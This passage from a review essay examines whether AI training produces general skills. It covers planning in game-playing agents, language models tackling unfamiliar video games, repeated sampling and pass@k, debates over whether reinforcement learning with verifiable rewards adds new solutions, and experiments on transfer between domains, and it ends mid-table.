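They also trained a small classifier to predict that later move from the network's internal values. The classifier was right 92 percent of the time in positions with a single best line of play. This is good evidence that the network considers a future move before choosing the present one. It is weaker evidence of search in Vendrov's sense, which requires evaluating many candidates. The experiments followed one line, in positions chosen because they had a clear continuation.

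In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and co-authors found something closer to a full search procedure in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network runs several rounds of computation before each move, but its designers had not given it any planning procedure.

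The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal values the direction in which the agent would later step or push a box on each square. These readings formed routes, which the network built forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. It replaced routes that turned out badly. The researchers could make the agent follow a different route by changing the internal values to represent it, which suggests that the plans guide the agent's actions. Extra rounds of computation before the first move also helped the agent solve more puzzles.

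So training can produce a search procedure as well as heuristics, at least in a network that runs several rounds of computation. The result partly supports Wentworth, who expected training on varied tasks to produce a procedure that accepts almost any goal, but this agent had learned to plan only in Sokoban.

### One algorithm, a new network for each game

AlphaZero used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters. The games shared a learning method that engineers had written, but nothing the program learned about chess helped it with shogi. *Learning to Play* adds that people still had to design the network's input and output layers for each game, whereas general game-playing programs derive them from the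 rules.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's MuZero, first published in 2019, instead learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through those predictions. It matched AlphaZero's level at the three board games and set new records on 57 Atari video games. The trained network played Atari games well even without search, and its developers suggested that during training the network had absorbed the benefits of searching.

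MuZero also needed a new network for every game. Even the version designed to use less data trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, which is more than a month of continuous play.

An agent trained on one game may fail after a small change to that game. Ken Kansky and co-authors showed this in *Schema Networks* (2017) with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained a standard reinforcement learning agent until it played well, then tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. In one version the paddle was slightly higher on the screen, and in another an extra wall stood in the ball's way. The agent's scores fell sharply, although a person would barely notice the higher paddle. The researchers' own system, which learned how objects affect one another, performed much better, but it was given information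 about the objects instead of having to detect them from raw pixels.

In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one network with a single set of parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents, and it reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. This breadth alone does not show that learning transfers between tasks. Gato's developers tested transfer separately by training it further on tasks they had held back. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks, but not with the Atari game Boxing.

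### Learning an unfamiliar video game

The philosophy paper *Language and Thought* proposes testing general reasoning by whether an AI system can learn to play almost any video game as well as a person, with a similar amount of practice. In May 2025, the paper stated that no AI system could do this and that game-playing programs generally needed orders of magnitude more practice than people.

Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues have since argued that AI is still far from passing a test like this. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarizes their case against three approaches. Reinforcement learning produces systems that master one game but fail when colors or positions change. Tree search is more general, but it needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text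 but few records of play, and they lack ways to build up knowledge over a long game. The researchers argue that when language models do succeed, they often rely on software written for that game to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out actions.

Their proposed test is to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a person would need. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their view that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. It also reports that a curiosity-driven agent needed 4 million interactions, or about 37 hours, to finish a game, whereas people usually work out new mechanics in less than 10 hours. Finishing a game and working out its mechanics are different achievements, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the gap is smaller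 than "orders of magnitude".

Broader tests in early 2026 supported the critics. *AI GameStore* (2026), published in February, tested seven leading models on 100 games, and on most of them the best model scored less than 10 percent of the human average. After Togelius updated a game-playing benchmark to include language models, he said "They absolutely suck" in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*.

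SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in 2025, showed signs of progress. According to DeepMind, it could play some 3D games that it had not trained on. Popular Science describes it as combining an existing game-playing agent with the reasoning of Google's language model Gemini.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's general model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten the commercial games Pokémon FireRed, an adventure game, and Slay the Spire, a card game. The model had also solved the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

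The model had less help than the critics' description suggests. For Pokémon, its harness gave it only images of the game. The harness that Gemini 2.5 Pro used to finish the older Pokémon Blue in 2025 also read information from the game's memory and supplied a map. For Slay the Spire, GPT-5.6 Sol used Codex, OpenAI's general agent software, to operate a computer. Codex keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarizes long histories, which also raised the model's score on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. These features do help with memory, but OpenAI did not design them for a particular game.

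People have published many guides to Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire, and the model's training data probably included a lot of them. Beating these games therefore shows that the model can apply knowledge over thousands of actions, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after the model's training data ended. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used Codex to beat one of the game's randomized daily challenges. This counts against the NYU researchers' claim that a language model facing a new game meets "almost certain failure".

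However, the game is a sequel and shares much of its design with the original, so success may require only near transfer. OpenAI reports one successful challenge but does not say how many attempts failed or compare the result with first-time human players' results. Togelius and his colleagues asked for a much harder test, with a hundred very different games and a human amount of practice on each.

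## Experiments on repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

In mathematics and programming, each attempt at a problem takes little compute and a program can often check it, so researchers can count a language model's failures as well as its successes. Their experiments test whether training teaches models to solve new problems, or whether the models only find, after many tries, answers they could already produce.

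### More attempts, more solutions

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

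Some of the weakest models gained the most. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. But the eight Pythia models, which had been trained on less code, solved none. Repeated sampling multiplies a model's existing chance of success, and the Pythia models' chance was too small for 10,000 attempts to produce a solution.

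Coverage usually grew steadily but ever more slowly. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe it after k attempts with the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this shape through the two SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27 percent at five attempts, close to the 29.6 percent that they measured, and about 70 percent at 2,500. Going from 56 to 70 percent would therefore take ten times as much computation. The easy problems fall within a few attempts, and those that remain have smaller and smaller chances of success per attempt.

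Repeated sampling could still be cost-effective. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o, a stronger but more expensive model, cost $39 and solved only 24 percent of the problems.

### When nothing can check the answers

These gains depend on a verifier. In SWE-bench Lite, the software's own tests show which attempts work. Mathematical word problems usually have no such test, so someone has to choose among conflicting answers.

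Brown and colleagues tested common methods for choosing among a model's answers, using Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. The methods included majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer, and a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. The methods picked a wrong answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved at least once.

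Voting fails when one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 5 percent of the time and that wrong answer 30 percent of the time, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A reward model can in principle recognize a rare right answer, but more attempts also produce more wrong answers that it may overrate.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

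Coverage after k attempts is the same thing as pass@k averaged over a set of problems. Making exactly k attempts per problem would give a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is then 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

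A trained model can outperform its base model when k, the number of attempts per problem, is small, and do worse when k is large. Suppose the base model solves problems A and B 5 percent of the time each, and the trained model solves A 90 percent of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves an average of 45 percent of the problems and the base model 5 percent. The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. With 100 attempts, the base model leads by 99 percent to 50 percent, because it almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B.

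### The case that training adds no new solutions

In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that real models follow this pattern. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

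The mathematics experiments used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American high-school competition. Experiments on programming and on problems with images started from models that already had some training beyond the base stage.

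In all three areas, the trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. They held out another 821 problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved.

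| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the model kept improving on the training problems, but its single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems barely rose, and it could solve fewer and fewer of them within 256 attempts.

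"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those.

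Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, widened the range of problems a model could solve more readily than RLVR did. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, whether the two were given few attempts or many. A model of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems than it could after RLVR.

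Yue and colleagues' evidence that RLVR adds little is stronger than their evidence that it narrows what a model can solve. When they compared six RLVR algorithms, all six trained models slightly outscored the base model on the MATH500 benchmark at 256 attempts, with 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. The base model's score also left almost no room to show a gain. They left open whether much more training could eventually take a model past its base.

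Even if RLVR adds no new solutions, it can greatly reduce the amount of search needed. A base model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time needs 20 attempts on average, while a model that solves it 90 percent of the time needs about one. Without a verifier, those 20 attempts may be of little use, as the voting results show. RLVR uses a verifier during training so that the model relies less on one afterward, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its own searches.

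### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

The usual RLVR method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model make a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The method then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A rare success has a large effect on training. If only one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, while each failure's is about −0.4.

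If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The same happens if all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn about the problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group contains both successes and failures. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance for a group of G attempts is

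1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

Yue and colleagues used groups of eight. At that size, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a useful signal in 99 percent of groups. That share falls to 34 percent for a problem it solves 5 percent of the time, and to about one group in 125 for a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts. The model therefore almost never gets a signal from the hardest problems, which it could learn the most from.

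AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one side wins every game of Go, so even random play produced wins as well as losses. A language model choosing random words would almost never prove a theorem. Reinforcement learning on language models therefore has to start from a base model good enough to sometimes find a solution, and Yue and colleagues suspect that this dependence also confines the trained model to the kinds of solution the base model can already produce.

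Training on easier problems may get around this. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on easier ones may raise its chance of solving a harder one until some groups of samples include a success. That would be transfer from one problem to another, and much of the disagreement about RLVR is over how often such transfer happens.

### Similar gains with little or no training

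If RLVR mostly makes a model's likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. For example, probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent for three possible answers would become about 61, 19 and 19 percent.

A real model has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate this directly, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program, which uses no verifier, writes part of an answer, then repeatedly picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. After each rewrite, it keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favors the one to which the model assigns a higher probability. It then extends the answer and repeats the process.

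This method raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 74.8 percent on MATH500, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.5 percent. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the sampling method scored 57.3 percent and the GRPO model, which had been trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7 percent. Changing a standard setting to make each word choice less random was enough to raise the base model to 69.0 percent on MATH500, about two-thirds of the gain from GRPO.

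The sampling method also preserved the base model's coverage over many attempts, whereas GRPO reduced it. But it generated about nine times as much text per answer, because it replaces training with a search at test time, guided by the probabilities the model assigns to its own outputs. The similar scores show that much of the ability was already in the base model, but they do not prove that GRPO changes the model's behavior in the same way as the sampling method.

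In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, always choosing the most probable next word, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. When the base model tried each problem 64 times with some randomness in its word choices, it solved all 29 at least once.

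This was not a hard test, since the base model solved these problems in 23.5 percent of single random attempts and solved 78 percent of them within eight attempts. The result shows that training can make a model more reliable at problems it already sometimes solves, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

Du and colleagues also examined a related model and found that a short period of training had mainly strengthened internal features connected with layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they strengthened these features directly in the base model, without training, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent. The trained model reached 17.5 percent. Much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in a format the grader could read, since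 the share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and co-authors argue the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They maintain that long, carefully controlled training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They suspect that earlier experiments stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, note that the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

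This criticism applies fairly well to the training run by Yue and colleagues. They used 128 problems per step from a set of 2,000, so by step 450 the model had trained on each problem about 29 times. Falling coverage under those conditions does not show what would happen with long training on many kinds of problem.

Du and colleagues also found some support for longer training. When they trained for 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so better formatting can't explain the gain. But they ran their 64-attempt test on a different model, so the base model may already have been able to solve these additional problems.

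### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues think that pass@k is misleading because it counts lucky answers. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning without guessing. Yue and colleagues present a base model's solution to an AIME problem about 900 residents and their possessions as an example of correct reasoning. At one point the model should subtract 905 from 2,024, but it subtracts 805 from 1,924 instead. Both numbers are too small by 100, so the errors cancel and the model arrives at the right answer, 73.

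Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by RLVR, using another language model to judge the reasoning and checking some of its judgments by hand. On this measure, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

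Training can also improve reasoning when the verifier sees only answers. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, faulty reasoning does so 20 percent of the time, and 30 percent of a model's attempts reason correctly. If each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.41. Attempts with correct reasoning earn more than this on average (0.9), so they become more likely, while the others earn less (0.2) and become less likely. This only works if some attempts succeed, so it does not help when every attempt in a group fails.

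Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the base model's successful solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess, and the curves for the remaining 18 had a similar shape. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

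But the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a trained model kept a significant lead over its base model in pass@k on recent programming problems, up to 1,024 attempts. Lucky answers explain some, but not all, of the base models' success at large k, and probably explain more of it in competition mathematics than in programming.

### Choosing problems at the edge of a model's ability

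Cai and colleagues tried to rescue the problems that give no signal. In June 2026 they reported results for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each of which went through three rounds of training. A round has three steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows how many attempts it needs to solve it.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that are barely solvable or just out of reach, and the model learns to imitate them.
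3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that are hard but still include enough it can sometimes solve.

On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

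Much of the improvement may come from the teacher. Imitating a teacher's solutions is distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to increase the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the teacher's solutions alone, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear. By their calculation, 256 failures on a problem make it likely that the base model's success rate was below about 1.2 percent, but do not prove that the model could never solve it.

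Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Wen and colleagues trusted one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge mathematical reasoning, yet here it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt. The test conditions may have kept it from solving problems it could otherwise solve, for instance by cutting off long answers. If so, part of the gain could come from the model adapting to those conditions.

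The average change of −0.5 for ordinary RLVR combines large gains and large losses. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2 to 36.7 percent on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts, while Llama 3.1 fell from 73.6 to 55.4 percent on MATH500. Ordinary RLVR therefore does not always narrow what a model can solve within a fixed number of attempts, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

### From small models to the strongest ones

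Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters because, as Wen and colleagues point out, RLVR is expensive. Researchers also need access to the base model, which the developers of the strongest closed systems generally don't provide.

Some of the findings should hold for models of any size. When rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right, a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no signal. But a stronger base model fails less often. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1 percent to 5 percent raises the share of groups that produce a signal from one in 125 to about one in three. Developers can also get more signal by rewarding partial progress, adding worked solutions or choosing problems of suitable difficulty.

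The experiments can't show how far a large model would get with much longer training on many kinds of task. Yue and colleagues said the methods they tested lacked larger-scale training and tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and tries again. The models they studied wrote a single answer and then received feedback on whether it was right.

On long tasks, finding old solutions more reliably is also harder to distinguish from solving new problems. In the earlier example of a hundred-step problem, a searcher with 90 percent reliability per step needed about 38,000 attempts. If training raises a model's reliability from 90 to 99 percent per step, it needs about three. The trained model has learned no new steps, and in a strict sense the base model could already do the task, but the base model would probably fail in all of 1,024 attempts.

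## Experiments on carrying skills from one domain to another

To find out whether a skill carries over, researchers train a model only on domain A and test it on domain B. They compare its score on B with its score before training, to see whether it improved, and with the score of a copy trained directly on B, to see how much improvement was possible.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 30 percent of a set of chemistry problems. A copy that practises only physics solves 42 percent, and a copy that practises chemistry for equally long solves 60 percent. The share of the direct gain that carries over is

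(A-trained − untrained) / (B-trained − untrained) = (42 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 40 percent

A negative share means physics practice made the model worse at chemistry, and a share above 100 percent means it helped more than chemistry practice did. If chemistry practice raises the score by only two or three points, the share is unreliable because small random differences change it a lot.

A large share can also mislead, because the model may have learned only to write its final answer where the grading program reads it. Or practice in A may have drawn out knowledge of B that the model already had from its text training.

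### From games to algebra

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presented more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The categories include algebra, algorithms (such as listing the entries of a grid in spiral order), logic, games (such as small sudokus) and "cognition" (such as finding a rule from examples). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on a single category, and tested them on others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they reported no result.

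| Tested on | Untrained | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
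| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

The score rose in 13 of the 16 combinations. The most surprising result is the gain of almost 22 points in algebra after training on games. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the model learned to satisfy several constraints at once, a skill that helps in both domains. But in a separate experiment, training on games raised the score on a game left out of training only from 0 to 3.3 percent. If the skill barely carried over to another game, it is unlikely to explain such a large gain in algebra.

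A more mundane explanation is that the model learned how to present an answer. Training gave a small extra reward for the right format, and the models learned the format first. Although the scores in the table count only correct answers, formatting can still affect them because a program normally has to find an answer before it can mark it correct. Formatting problems may partly explain the untrained model's score of 0.8 percent in geometry, where some tasks require coordinates rounded to three decimal places. The table also has no scores for models trained directly on the tested category, so readers cannot use it to calculate what share of the possible gain carried over.

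The researchers also trained two models on their generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested them on the competition problems in MATH. The gain depended heavily on the model. The Qwen model's score rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent, while the score of a Llama model of similar size rose only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent.

### Between mathematics and conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores and compares mathematics with open-ended conversation. Each copy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 5,000 prompts. For mathematics, a verifier compared the final answer with the known answer. Conversation has no known answers, so a reward model trained on human preferences scored each reply.

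In the table, "other domain" means conversation practice for the two mathematics tests and mathematics practice for the two conversation tests. Another language model judged the conversations. The last column gives the result of the formula above.

| Test | Untrained | Other domain | Same domain | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 93% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 11.7 | 14.3 | 61% |
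| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |

Yin and colleagues call the transfer asymmetric. Conversation practice was nearly as good for mathematics as mathematics practice, but mathematics practice was much less effective for conversation than conversation practice. The shares that carried over mostly fit this pattern, though the contrast depends on the tests, since a smaller share carried over to AIME than to Arena-Hard.

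The two kinds of practice differed in both their rewards and their prompts, so the researchers also had the reward model score answers to the mathematics problems. This raised the AlpacaEval score only from 29.9 to 34.3. The reward model helped much more when the prompts were conversations, where replies can differ in more than the final answer.

It is less clear why conversation practice helps with mathematics. The conversation prompts covered many subjects, so the two domains were not cleanly separate. The reward model had twice as many parameters as the model in training, and Yin and colleagues think it may have recognized correct reasoning. With only 1,000 conversation prompts instead of 5,000, the model reached 76.4 percent on MATH500, which gave it almost two-thirds of the full gain. Such quick improvement fits better with practice making existing knowledge easier to use than with the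 model learning mathematics from conversation.

The programming results support the same interpretation. Training on the mathematics prompts, which contained almost no programming, raised the model's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. In a larger version with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 32.9 to 87.2 percent. The larger model was probably at least as capable of programming as the smaller one before training, so its low starting score suggests that it often failed to respond in the way the test required.

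### Separating reasoning from format

Yin and colleagues checked for this problem on MATH500 by sorting the mistakes. Before training, 1.8 percent of the answers had correct reasoning but the wrong format, and 26.6 percent had faulty reasoning. After conversation practice, these figures fell to 0.8 and 20.0 percent. Better formatting therefore accounts for only 1.0 of the 7.6 points gained. The other 6.6 points came from better reasoning, which the model may have learned in practice or already had in some form.

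The effect of format was much larger in Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They made false statements by dropping one condition from each of a set of true theorems. For instance, every even number greater than 2 is composite, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, and 2 is the counterexample. They first trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to imitate 1,000 worked counterexamples, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,500 other false statements, with a small program to check each attempt.

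On new false statements, the model's success rate rose from 30 to 35 percent after imitation and to 50 percent after reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems that had not appeared in this training. On MATH-500, its success rate rose from 13 to 55 percent after imitation and to 65 percent after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it fell from 83 to 82 percent after imitation, then rose to 88 percent after reinforcement learning.

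Zouak and colleagues cite the 52-point gain on MATH-500 as some of their best evidence that finding counterexamples improves mathematical reasoning in general. But they concede that the untrained model scored 13 percent largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 percent on the same benchmark for an untrained base model of the same family and size, higher than Zouak and colleagues' model scored even after training. Most of the 52 points therefore probably reflect the test conditions.

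The GSM8K result is the better evidence, because the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly on that test. The gain of about five points appeared only after reinforcement learning and was larger than the variation between four repetitions of the training. This looks like real transfer, though only between two kinds of mathematics. No copy of the model was trained on grade-school problems for comparison, so it is unclear what share of the possible gain this represents.

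The same experiment produced negative transfer. Every statement in the training data was false. After imitation, when the researchers asked the model whether each of 347 true theorems was true or false, it called 70 percent of them false. The untrained model had called only 2.6 percent false, although it often ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

The reward determined whether reinforcement learning repaired the damage. One scheme gave partial credit for a wrong counterexample that met some of the conditions and deducted points for declining to give one. The other gave zero for either a failed attempt or declining. The model became about equally good at finding counterexamples under both schemes. But when shown true theorems with the same kind of prompt as in training, it recognized 66 percent of them after the second scheme and only 33 percent after the first, which had taught it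 to always attempt a counterexample.

### Domains that need their own practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested how far skills transfer across six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. For logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it), they improved substantially only after training in that same domain.

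The researchers suspect this is because the base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in their text training. On this view, practice on code teaches a model to use mathematics it already knows rather than teaching it new mathematics, and the model has much less knowledge to draw on for logic grids. The paper also cites experiments in which random or even deliberately wrong rewards improved Qwen models' mathematics scores. If rewards that carry no information can produce a gain, a gain after practice in another domain is weak evidence that a skill transferred.

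Difficulty may be part of the explanation. Even within mathematics and programming, easy benchmarks gained more from practice in other domains than hard ones. The benchmarks with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much text about each domain the base models' training data contained, so their results can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

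A related experiment supports the view that earlier text training plays a role in transfer. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) removed the mathematics problems from a large collection of questions in many fields and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the rest. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 63.0 to 78.0 percent. Other researchers had trained the same base model on mathematics, and their version scored 76.3 percent, so training without mathematics problems did at least as well. But the same method raised a Llama model's score by only 4 points and a Gemma model's by about as much.

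The Llama and Gemma models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from learning how to answer. The Qwen model's developers offer a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 75.4 percent on the same test, almost as much as the model that Yu and colleagues trained. It seems that the base model could already do much of the mathematics, and that several kinds of further training could bring this ability out. The remaining questions probably included physics and other subjects that require calculation, so any transfer to them was near transfer.

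Transfer can also look smaller than it is when models don't answer in the format a test requires. Cheng and colleagues tested models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, which had practised all six domains, scored 39.4 percent, while two models that had practised mainly mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 percent. The test gives credit for partly correct answers, so even random guesses in the right format should score higher than the two mathematics models did. Those models probably often failed to write an answer that the grader could read.

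Practice in one domain can also harm skills in others. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier problems from the mathematics training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but its score on HumanEval fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on a mixture of all six domains avoided most such losses. With the same 3,000 problems per domain, the mixture usually matched or beat practice in a single domain. A developer who wants a broadly capable model can therefore train on many domains instead of relying on skills to carry over, provided that each domain has problems and a verifier.

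### Imitation and practice

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the training method matters as much as the subject. They surveyed more than 20 open models that do well at mathematics. Most had not improved in other domains, and many had become worse at tasks such as following instructions. Models trained to imitate written solutions generally did worse outside mathematics than those trained by reinforcement learning.

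The surveyed models differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics problems, one by imitating a larger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
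| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
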